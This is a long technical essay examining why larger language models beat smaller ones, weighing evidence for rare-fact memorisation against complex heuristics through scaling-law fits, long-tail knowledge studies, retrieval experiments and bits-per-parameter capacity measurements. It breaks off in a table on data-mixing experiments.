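# Why larger language models outperform smaller ones: rare facts, complex heuristics and the evidence for each

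## Two guesses about why size helps

A large language model is a neural network that reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A model's size is the number of parameters it has. Small research models have a few million, while some commercial systems have hundreds of billions. When two models train on the same text, the larger one nearly always predicts better. Researchers can forecast roughly how much better, but they still disagree about why.

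Jason Wei offered two reasons why size helps in *Some intuitions about large language models*, a blog post he wrote while a researcher at OpenAI. The first is that a large model can store a huge amount of factual knowledge in its parameters, while a small one cannot store much. The second is that a large model can learn "complex heuristics", rules that combine several pieces of context to make a prediction. A small model has less capacity and might learn only "first-order correlations", Wei's informal term for simple regularities such as which word tends to follow which.

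Wei's *Intuitions on language models*, a 2024 conference talk, presents the same ideas on a slide comparing small and large models. On the slide, small models have few parameters, so only some facts are worth the space to memorise. Large models are "more generous with memorizing tail knowledge", meaning facts that each appear very rarely in the training text but are numerous together. Wei and Chung's *Stanford CS25*, a joint lecture by the two OpenAI colleagues, explains that a model with room for a million facts has to keep the ones that lower its loss most, and that a model that still makes grammar mistakes will not get the maths problem exactly right.

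Wei calls these reasons "hand-wavy" in the blog post and guesses on the slide. He ran no experiment to support either one, so they are best read as hypotheses, and they need to be made more precise before anyone can test them.

### How loss measures prediction

During training, the right answer is the token that comes next in the text. Wei's lecture uses the phrase "Dartmouth students like to", after which a model might give "drink" a probability of 0.6 and "study" 0.3. The penalty for each token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the next word is "drink", the penalty is 0.74 bits; if it is "study", 1.74 bits; and if it is "zucchini", with a probability of one in a million, about 20 bits. Doubling the probability of the right token lowers the penalty by one bit. The loss is the average penalty over all tokens, and training adjusts the parameters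 to reduce it. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which give the loss in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Developers still use this number to guide their work. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on the company's held-out test data, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. It links a model at about 0.76 to a run of breakthroughs in mathematics. Such figures are hard to compare between companies because, as Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they shift with the test text and with how a model splits text into tokens. They also leave out whatever a model gains after this first stage of training. On Zvi's reading of the data, GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4 by this measure, almost three years later. Explaining why size lowers loss therefore explains only part of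 AI progress, though a large part.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the results:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *L*₀ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The size term, *A*/*N*ᵃ, is the loss that remains because the model is finite, even after perfect training. The data term, *B*/*D*ᵇ, is the loss that remains because training stopped after *D* tokens. Both terms shrink as power laws, so each doubling of *N* or *D* removes a fixed fraction of the corresponding term.

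The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published figure and refitted the formula. They traced the error to an optimiser that had stopped too early and to rounding in the published values. Their version is

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

in nats. On these numbers, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about 21 per cent.

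The formula helps separate the effects of size, data and compute (the total arithmetic of training, roughly 6*ND* operations), which usually grow together. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla to compare with an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, over four times its training tokens and about the same compute, and it beat Gopher across a large range of tests. The corrected fit gives the following values for both models, and for two hypothetical smaller models with unlimited data.

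| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Imaginary | 10 billion | unlimited | 0.160 | 0 | 1.978 |
| Imaginary | 1 billion | unlimited | 0.357 | 0 | 2.174 |

Gopher did better than Chinchilla on the size term, but its disadvantage on the data term was larger. The third decimal place of the predicted losses is not very reliable, because the largest models used to fit the formula had only about 16 billion parameters, far fewer than Chinchilla or Gopher. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's forecasts get less accurate the further they extrapolate in compute. Chinchilla's overall advantage is well supported, though, because Hoffmann's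 team trained the model and measured its performance.

Most comparisons between larger and smaller models vary more than *N*. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that because the two exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with budget. It stays near 20, so a developer who follows the recipe and doubles the parameters also doubles the data and quadruples the compute. Other developers deliberately depart from the recipe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained far beyond that ratio because they cost less to run afterwards. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) advises readers to treat scale as several correlated variables. Wei's two guesses are about *N*, so the cleanest evidence for or against them comes from models that differ in *N* but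 were trained on the same text.

### Loss as a sum over very many tasks

The formula describes how far loss falls, but not which predictions improve. To address that, Wei suggests viewing next-token prediction as a huge collection of tasks. A model needs world knowledge to continue "The capital of Azerbaijan is" and arithmetic to continue "3 + 8 + 4 =". Most real text is less clear-cut. Wei goes through the Wikipedia phrase "Biden married Neilia Hunter, a student" token by token. Predicting "Hunter" requires a fact, the comma requires punctuation, and "a" requires something like grammar, while "student" is almost impossible to guess.

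The overall loss is then a weighted sum:

*L* = *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + *w*₃*L*₃ + …

where *Lᵢ* is the average loss on tokens of kind *i* and *wᵢ* is the share of the text that such tokens make up. The blog post gives every task the same tiny weight, 10⁻¹⁰. A later slide deck by Wei, *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, writes the sum for accuracy instead of loss and makes the weights unequal: 0.005 for knowledge, 0.0001 for maths, 0.000001 for spatial reasoning. These are illustrations, not measurements. They do show why a fall in loss from 4 to 3 need not spread evenly. Grammar may already be near perfect, in which case the gain has to come from somewhere else. Wei adds that single abilities can appear suddenly while the total falls smoothly, a claim that other researchers dispute.

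The weights have a long tail because people write a great deal about a few subjects and a little about an enormous number. Word counts closely follow this pattern, with the *k*-th most common word appearing about 1/*k* times as often as the most common one. If a million facts followed the same pattern, the top thousand would account for 52 per cent of all mentions and the other 999,000 for 48 per cent. The rarest would appear once in about 14 million mentions. Each of the 999,000 would have a negligible effect on the loss, but together they would matter almost as much as the top thousand.

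A small calculation shows how this could add up. Take a million rare facts, each needed once per 100 million tokens. Suppose that knowing a fact saves 10 bits when it comes up, which is the difference between giving the right token a probability of 1 in 2,048 and giving it 1 in 2. One fact lowers the average loss by 10/100,000,000, or a ten-millionth of a bit per token. The whole million lower it by

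1,000,000 × (1/100,000,000) × 10 = 0.1 bits per token.

That is 0.07 nats, nearly as much as Chinchilla's entire size term in the table. A model with room for only 100,000 of the facts would gain 0.01 bits. So the gain from rare facts is at least the right order of magnitude to explain why size helps.

But a complex heuristic that applies to one token in 50 and saves 5 bits each time would also lower the average loss by 0.1 bits. A loss curve cannot show which of the two happened, so testing Wei's guesses requires looking at which predictions improved.

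### What would count for and against

If the memorisation guess is right, two models of different sizes trained on the same text should do about equally well on facts that the text repeats thousands of times, and the larger model should do increasingly better than the smaller one as the facts get rarer. Putting the needed fact into the prompt should close much of the gap. It would count against the guess if larger models improved equally on common and rare facts, or if small models missed rare facts while they still had storage to spare, since a lack of storage would not explain those misses.

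The heuristics guess implies that simple word statistics should reproduce most of what a small model predicts, and that larger models should gain most where the next token depends on several parts of the context, even when no rare fact is involved. This is hard to check because a simple correlation and a fuller rule often predict the same word. In one of Wei's examples, Iroh goes into the kitchen to make tea, Zuko stands next to him, and the text continues "Zuko left the". A model that tracks where people are will predict "kitchen", but so will a model that merely repeats the last place mentioned. A good test needs cases where the two methods give different answers. Wei cites an experiment of this kind, in which only large models followed deliberately flipped labels in their prompts.

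A small model that masters a general rule would be evidence against the heuristics guess, as would a large model whose advantage vanishes once a test no longer requires rare facts. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) report something like the first case. They trained small networks on character-level toy tasks and found that the smaller ones extended arithmetic to unseen cases but failed to memorise facts, while the larger ones did the opposite. Toy networks are very different from a model trained on web text, but the result agrees with Wei's slide about facts and is the opposite of what the slide would suggest about rules.

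Wei also connected the two guesses to a network's shape. When asked in the lecture what inside a model makes the difference, he said that more layers could probably encode a more complex function and more breadth could probably encode more facts. Wei and colleagues had earlier reasoned that a problem with *l* sequential steps might need a network at least on the order of *l* layers deep. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* gives different main reasons why width and depth help. In that account, a model packs more features into its internal representation than the representation has dimensions, and extra width helps by making those features overlap less. Extra layers help mostly by averaging out one another's errors. If Liu is right, much of the benefit of depth has little to do with complex rules.

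### Three meanings of "cannot"

Both guesses depend on what small models cannot do, but "cannot" covers three different situations. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Why Larger Models Learn More*.

A small model may be unable to *represent* a skill or a body of facts, meaning that no setting of its parameters would produce the right predictions. Or a suitable setting may exist, but the model cannot *learn it from this data*, because training on this mixture of text uses its parameters for more common or simpler things. Or the model may just be *undertrained*, and would learn the skill or facts from more tokens.

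The last of these can be checked by training the small model for longer. If it stops improving before it reaches the goal, the next step is to train a model of the same size on the missing skill alone, or with many more examples of it. If that works, the small model had enough capacity and the problem was the mixture of training data. Failure suggests that a model of that size can't represent the skill, but doesn't prove it, because a different training method might have worked.

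The scaling law suggests that undertraining doesn't fully explain why smaller models do worse. Huang and colleagues compare the loss a small model would reach with unlimited data to the loss a larger model reaches on a finite budget. Even with unlimited text, the hypothetical 10-billion-parameter model in the table falls just short of Chinchilla, and the 1-billion-parameter model remains far behind. Under the corrected fit, a model smaller than about one-seventh the size of a compute-optimal one never catches up with it, however much data it sees. This assumes that the power law holds with unlimited data, and Huang and colleagues concede that it may not.

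The formula does not separate the other two meanings. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the size term as the shortfall of the best possible network with *N* parameters, which is a claim about what such a network can represent. But their data came from networks trained in the ordinary way on ordinary mixtures of text, so the same term would also include any failure to learn from the mixture.

Wei's wording alternates between a limit on what a model can represent and competition within the training mixture. "Can't memorize as much knowledge" describes a limit on the whole collection of facts, so a small model may have room for any one of a million facts but not for all of them. "Memorization is costly" describes competition. The difference matters more for heuristics, because a small model that fails at arithmetic after training on web text may have had plenty of room for arithmetic but used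 it for something else.

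## Counting the documents behind each answer

Testing the memorisation guess on real text requires knowing how rare each fact was in a model's training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues ran the main early test in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). They counted the training documents related to each of thousands of factual questions and compared the counts with the accuracy of models of different sizes.

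### How the counting worked

The question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" connects two entities, Dante and Florence. The team counted every document that mentioned both, because the connection can be stated in many ways and a search for one particular sentence would miss most of the documents that state it. Earlier research had shown that when a text mentions both entities in a fact, it often states the fact too.

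They found the mentions with an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The text included the training data of two families of open models: GPT-Neo, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 560 million to 176 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA, which draws on trivia websites, and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. If a question named several entities, they used the one that appeared most often alongside the answer.

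The method is crude. The team read one matched document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33 per cent of the documents contained enough to answer the question, while another 27 per cent were relevant but insufficient. Precision is therefore about 60 per cent, or 33 per cent if only documents with a full answer count. The team also dropped questions with no matching documents, because a count of zero probably meant a linking error. The test therefore leaves out facts that the training text never states.

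Requiring both entities was still useful. Counts of documents with only the question's entity, or only the answer's, also rose with accuracy. But that relationship disappeared among questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times, the questions that matter most for rare facts.

### Accuracy rises with the count

Each prompt gave the model four sample questions with answers, followed by a new question to answer from memory. On TriviaQA, BLOOM-176B's accuracy rose from 25 per cent on questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55 per cent on those with about 10,000, or roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. Accuracy correlated strongly with document count for every model tested.

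At that rate, adding more text of the same kind is inefficient, since a corpus five times as large would add about 7 points. A different corpus wouldn't help much either, because the large text collections have similar gaps. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by document count in each of five collections, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97.

Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as BLOOM-560M. Such a large gap on the best-documented facts fits poorly with the simplest version of Wei's guess, in which a small model does about as well as a large one on common facts and worse on rare ones.

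### Is rarity the cause?

Questions about rare facts might just be harder. To check, the team took Natural Questions items that five people had answered and scored one person's answers against those of the other four. Human accuracy was highest on questions with few relevant documents, the reverse of the pattern in models. But these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the comparison shows that the rare questions are easy to answer with the text at hand, not whether they are harder to answer from memory.

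A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The deletions removed about 30 per cent of C4, and the second model trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The team therefore compared the models only on the questions whose documents they had deleted.

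On questions that originally had many relevant documents, the second model did much worse than the first. This is good evidence that models answer common questions because the training text covers them so often. On questions with few documents, accuracy hardly changed, but the first model had already done poorly on those. If a model gets 5 out of 100 questions right, removing the documents can lower that number by at most five. So the experiment cannot show how much a handful of documents helps with a rare fact. It also compared only all the documents with none, and used one model size, so it doesn't show whether a larger model needs fewer documents.

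### Repeating the count with open corpora

Later studies improved the counting by using smaller models with fully public training data. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia. They labelled the mentions of each entity in the text, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. Another language model checked the passages they retrieved for each entity and judged that more than 97 per cent mentioned it. For searches on names and aliases, the figure fell as low as 27 per cent. With the better counts, the number of passages containing both entities again predicted accuracy best.

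*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) did something similar for nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web documents. A search engine found up to 100 candidate documents per question, and a language model then confirmed which ones answered it. The models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 confirmed documents as on those with 1 to 5.

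The 561-million-parameter models showed no such rise, which the study attributes to a lack of capacity to memorise. But these models may simply have been unable to handle the questions at all, since they scored only about 2 per cent even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The same doubt applies to other comparisons with very small models, including BLOOM-560M.

Studies of OLMo, another family of models with public training data, support the same conclusion. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicted recall across languages, from early in training. For some types of fact, such as which country a city is in, a simple linear formula can turn the model's internal representation of the subject into that of the answer. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency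 in Language Models* (2025) found that such formulas usually appeared once subjects and answers of that type occurred together often enough on average, even early in training.

### Which facts does size help with?

It is well established that accuracy depends on frequency. It is less clear whether larger models gain mainly on rare facts, and the best-known evidence suggests that they do not. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, because existing question sets mostly covered popular subjects. The researchers sampled facts of 16 types from the database Wikidata, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and turned them into questions with fixed templates. They measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page rather than by counting training documents.

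The team tested ten models, and larger ones did better overall. GPT-3 answered 35 per cent of the questions correctly, while the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo answered 25 per cent. But most of the improvement came from popular subjects, with more than about 10,000 views a month. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15 and 16 per cent, and the much larger GPT-3 scored only 19 per cent. Some of these correct answers may have been guesses, since a person's name can suggest a nationality and "red" is a fair guess for a colour.

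Kandpal and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about size, finding steady gains on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The two studies defined rarity differently, and page views are a rougher measure than document counts because a popular subject can have obscure facts attached to it. But the disagreement remains even with better counting. In Gottesman and colleagues' Wikipedia models, which were even smaller, size helped with facts found in at least 100 passages and made little difference for rarer ones.

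A likely explanation is that size helps most with facts a model is on the verge of learning, and that these get rarer as models grow. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 open models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

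quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a stand-in for its frequency in the training text. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in quality. It gives these values for the most and least studied topics:

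| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 10 trillion (extrapolated) | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters helps with the common topic but hardly at all with the rare one. By 405 billion, there is little room left to improve on the common topic, so most further improvement has to come from the rare one. Whether size appears to help mainly with common facts or rare ones therefore depends on how large the models in a study are. Similarly, the real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, also found that recall of obscure web facts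 rose with size in recent released models.

This supports a modified version of Wei's guess, in which larger models learn more of the rare facts but small models haven't learned all the common ones either. Accuracy may also understate the gains on rare facts. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, it will probably still answer wrongly, but its loss on that token falls by 6.6 bits. Accuracy on PopQA can therefore stay flat while loss on the same facts falls.

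Document counts do not show why a small model misses a fact. The model may lack the capacity to store it. A rare fact also produces few training updates, and later updates from more common text can overwrite them, as the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains. A model could therefore miss the fact even if it had unused capacity.

### A quintillion parameters

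Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to know rare facts well. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and a straight line fitted the points with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. If the trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters to match the accuracy of humans or of a strong system built for the task. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵ (one quadrillion), as an example of the size required.

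That thousandfold difference shows how sensitive the estimate is to the slope of the line. The BLOOM models span about 2.5 tenfold steps in size. One quintillion parameters is another 6.75 steps beyond the largest model, and one quadrillion is 3.75 steps beyond it. A line 1.8 times as steep would lower the estimate from one quintillion to one quadrillion. An R² of 0.98 shows that the line fits the models tested, but it is little help in judging whether the line continues to models millions of times larger.

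Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the line must eventually flatten, though it may get steeper first. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, also found a straight line, with accuracy rising about 16 points per tenfold increase in size across 93 open models. But when Li divided the questions into seven levels of obscurity, each level followed its own S-shaped curve. A tenfold increase was worth about 7 points on the easiest level, 30 in the middle and 2 on the hardest. Because the curves rise one after another, their average is close to a straight line. Some of this staggering results from the method, since Li assigned questions to levels according to which models could answer them.

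Extrapolating from an S-shaped curve gives a far smaller number. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic, though their published coefficients give a figure closer to 33 trillion. Both are more than 10,000 times smaller than a quintillion. The tasks and targets differ, so this doesn't correct the earlier figure, and it still extrapolates far beyond the models in the fit. But it shows how much such estimates depend on the choice of curve.

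Both estimates also assume that training stays the same. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) describes a model trained on a trillion tokens of extra study text generated from Wikipedia, mixed with ordinary data. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.2 to 23.5 per cent, higher than that of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Presenting facts more often and in more forms produced a gain that would otherwise have required a much larger model.

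### Supplying the fact instead

A model can also answer questions about rare facts using retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. The model can then read the fact instead of recalling it. If small models do worse because they lack facts, retrieval should help them most on questions about rare facts.

Kandpal and colleagues first tested an ideal case, giving GPT-Neo models the 300 words of Wikipedia around the correct answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on questions about rare facts. The usual trend reversed, and the models, like the human raters, did better on questions with fewer relevant documents. The team then gave the models the top three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search. Accuracy still improved at every level of rarity, but the search was somewhat worse at finding rare facts, so some of the disadvantage on those questions remained.

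On PopQA, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved paragraph beat GPT-3 without retrieval, which scored 35 per cent. Retrieval also raised GPT-3's score by about 7 points, to roughly 42 per cent, so GPT-3 led the smaller model by at most about 7 points when both used retrieval. Without retrieval, GPT-3 had led even the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo by 10 points. The memorisation guess predicts this narrowing, although GPT-3 differed from the GPT-Neo models in training as well as size.

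Retrieval can also introduce errors. Mallen and colleagues found that it corrected 17 per cent of GPT-3's answers but turned 10 per cent from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer in 88 per cent of the corrected cases but only 14 per cent of the cases where retrieval introduced an error. The team therefore tried retrieving only for less popular subjects and relying on the model's memory for the rest. GPT-3's best score with this method was 46.5 per cent, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike.

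Larger models can also do better when the prompt includes the relevant passage. Gu and colleagues gave their nanochat models reading-comprehension questions together with the Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. The models with about 2 billion parameters answered roughly 70 to 78 per cent correctly, while the best 561-million-parameter model answered 8 per cent. Because the answers were in the prompts, a shortage of stored facts cannot explain the gap.

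## How much a model can store, and what it chooses to store

Nobody knows how much information a body of real text contains, so researchers cannot tell from document counts whether a small model misses a rare fact because it lacks the capacity to store it. Several teams have therefore trained models on invented data whose information content they could calculate exactly.

### Measuring facts in bits

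Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of fictional people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender at random, then described them in English sentences with varied wording. Because these details were random, a model could only get them right by storing them.

A choice among 300 equally likely universities carries log₂ 300 = 8.2 bits of information, and a choice among 67,200 birth dates carries 16. The six choices total 47.6 bits per person.

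To find out how much a model had stored, Allen-Zhu and Li added up its penalties on the tokens that state facts and ignored the filler around them. A model that guesses at random pays 47.6 bits per person and has stored nothing. A model that gives every fact a probability of 1 pays nothing, so it has stored all 47.6. For *N* people, the total is

stored bits = *N* × [(47.6 − penalty on facts) + (log₂ 160,000,000 − penalty on names)]

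The second part counts the bits needed to specify which of 160 million possible names appear in the data. With a million people, it adds about 7 bits per person, which brings the total to roughly 55 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, apart from small correction terms, a model can reach a given penalty only if its parameters hold at least this many bits.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, counting each appearance in any wording, storage in models with 1 million to 500 million parameters peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. A model with at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits of data learned almost everything, so the million biographies would need about 30 million parameters. A single pass through a large web crawl might expose a model to a famous fact a million times.

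The models could also use the facts they had stored. After practice questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half, and they lost accuracy only when they were close to their storage capacity. This depended on seeing each person's biography in varied wording. Models that saw one fixed biography per person could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it.

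### What changes the figure

The 2-bit figure applies to models trained for a long time on nothing but facts. The table shows how it changes under other conditions. Some values are approximate because they come from dividing the baseline by the reduction that Allen-Zhu and Li reported.

| Condition | Exposures per fact | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 1,000 | 2 |
| Facts only | 100 | 1 |
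| Parameters compressed to 8 bits each after training | 1,000 | 2 |
| Parameters compressed to 4 bits each after training | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| Seven-eighths junk text | 100 | 0.05 |
| Seven-eighths junk text | 1,000 | 0.8 |

Deep, narrow networks stored as much per parameter as shallow, wide ones, although networks with a single layer did slightly worse. This doesn't support Wei's suggestion that breadth encodes facts. After 1,000 exposures, several popular designs also reached about 2 bits per parameter, and so did networks without the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think models keep facts. Design mattered more when training was short. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as the LLaMA and Mistral designs, and removing the feed-forward layers reduced storage by a factor of more than 1.5.

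A mixture of experts is a network divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which run for each token. The version in the table used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time but kept about three-quarters of the storage. Li found a similar pattern in released models of this type, where total parameter count predicted knowledge of obscure facts better than the number active per token did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Li also found that newer open models knew no measurably more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests, which is what we would expect if storage had a fairly fixed limit.

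The junk text stood in for the low-value material that makes up much of the web. It consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average, so the models learned almost nothing about them. Even so, after 100 exposures the models had stored only one-twentieth as much about the people in the useful text as they did without junk. Since the models had stored almost none of the junk, it must have slowed the learning of everything else rather than used up space, which fits the partial recovery after 1,000 exposures. Junk that kept repeating the same 1,000 people did no harm.

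Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting a special marker token at the start of every useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. Labelling web pages with their domain names might have a similar effect in ordinary training.

### Other measurements of capacity

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each string carries 704. To measure how much a model had stored, they subtracted its total penalty on the strings from the strings' total information, and they enlarged the dataset until the result stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to the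 information in about 36,000 strings.

The two figures measure different things. Random strings have no grammar or meaning, so a model can only store them, and every stored bit counts toward the total. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to learn English sentence patterns and connect a name with an employer across 50 different phrasings. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. A million steps of 2,048 strings each would mean more than 50,000 passes through a dataset just large enough to fill the 6.9-million-parameter model. Their figure is closer to a ceiling on raw storage, while 2 bits is a better guide to facts that a model can use.

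Morris and colleagues then switched to real web text, where a model can also lower its loss by learning general patterns. Models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When the dataset grew beyond that capacity, they stored less about particular passages and began to predict unseen text better. This may be because a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common. Barron and White's toy networks fit this explanation, since the smaller ones generalised and the larger ones memorised. The explanation also complicates Wei's second guess, because limited capacity might push a small model towards general rules.

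Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues question whether storage grows only in proportion to size in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). They trained tiny one-layer networks on up to 49,920 random facts, such as the capital of a made-up country. With careful tuning and up to 40,000 exposures per fact, the number of facts a network could memorise perfectly grew exponentially with its width. They attribute the proportional growth found in earlier studies to short training and limited tuning.

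A parameter stored in 16 bits still cannot hold more than 16 bits of information. The exponential growth leaves out the network's embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every name in the data and grows with the number of facts. Since *N* random facts need storage at least proportional to *N*, most of that storage must be in the table. The result still shows how much training affects measured capacity, but few facts in web text get 40,000 exposures for a small model to learn from.

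Even at the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model can store very little of its training data. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That model can hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 training tokens. Once a model is full, it has to lose something to learn something new. *Forgetting in Language Models* illustrates this with a 6-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, which could not reach a low loss on its original data and on new data at the same time.

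But facts seem to need much less room than that. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. The estimate is loose, since it assumes less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. Yet a GPT-Neo model with 20 billion parameters answered only 25 per cent of the PopQA questions, which are about subjects with Wikipedia pages. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* offers the explanation that structured knowledge, such as the patterns of language, crowds out random facts, leaving them orders of magnitude less space than the parameter count suggests.

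### Facts that a model leaves out

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this competition directly in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed synthetic biographies, similar to Allen-Zhu and Li's, into web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the fact exactly. Random guessing would score 0.44 per cent.

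The first experiment varied model size while keeping the mixture the same. Models with 14 million to 410 million parameters were trained on 32 billion tokens containing biographies of 320,000 people. Accuracy stayed near zero below a critical size, then quickly rose past 60 per cent in larger models. This critical size was smaller when biographies made up more of the mixture.

Next they kept the model the same and varied the share of biographies in the training mixture. A 410-million-parameter model, trained with biographies of 1.28 million people, scored near zero when biographies made up 10, 20 or 30 per cent of its tokens, but 80 per cent when they made up 40 per cent. Accuracy rose steeply but less abruptly in a 70-million-parameter model trained with biographies of 320,000 people. Averaged over three runs, it was 0.8 per cent when biographies made up 25 per cent of the mixture, 7 per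 cent at 30, 28 per cent at 35 and 58 per cent at 45. The loss on biographies changed in a similar way, so the jumps do not come merely from scoring answers as right or wrong.

The two largest models also showed a jump as the share of biographies rose, but these runs are weaker evidence because the models were trained on far too little data to fill their capacity. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained on 2 billion tokens and the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 1 billion.

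Longer training barely helped. Gu and colleagues kept the biographies at 20 per cent of the training data and trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens. Its accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models had reached their storage capacity after about 1,000 exposures.

A shortage of space cannot explain this. Each biography holds about 55 bits, including the name, so 320,000 of them come to about 17 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-million-parameter model has room for 140 million. Gu and colleagues' data support the same conclusion without relying on that estimate. In another set of runs, they trained the model on three mixtures and adjusted the length of training so that the biographies appeared about 400 times in each.

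| Share of biographies | Biography tokens | Web tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 12.8 billion | 51.2 billion | 0.5 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 12.8 billion | 19.2 billion | 39.7 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 12.8 billion | 3.2 billion | 87.1 per cent |

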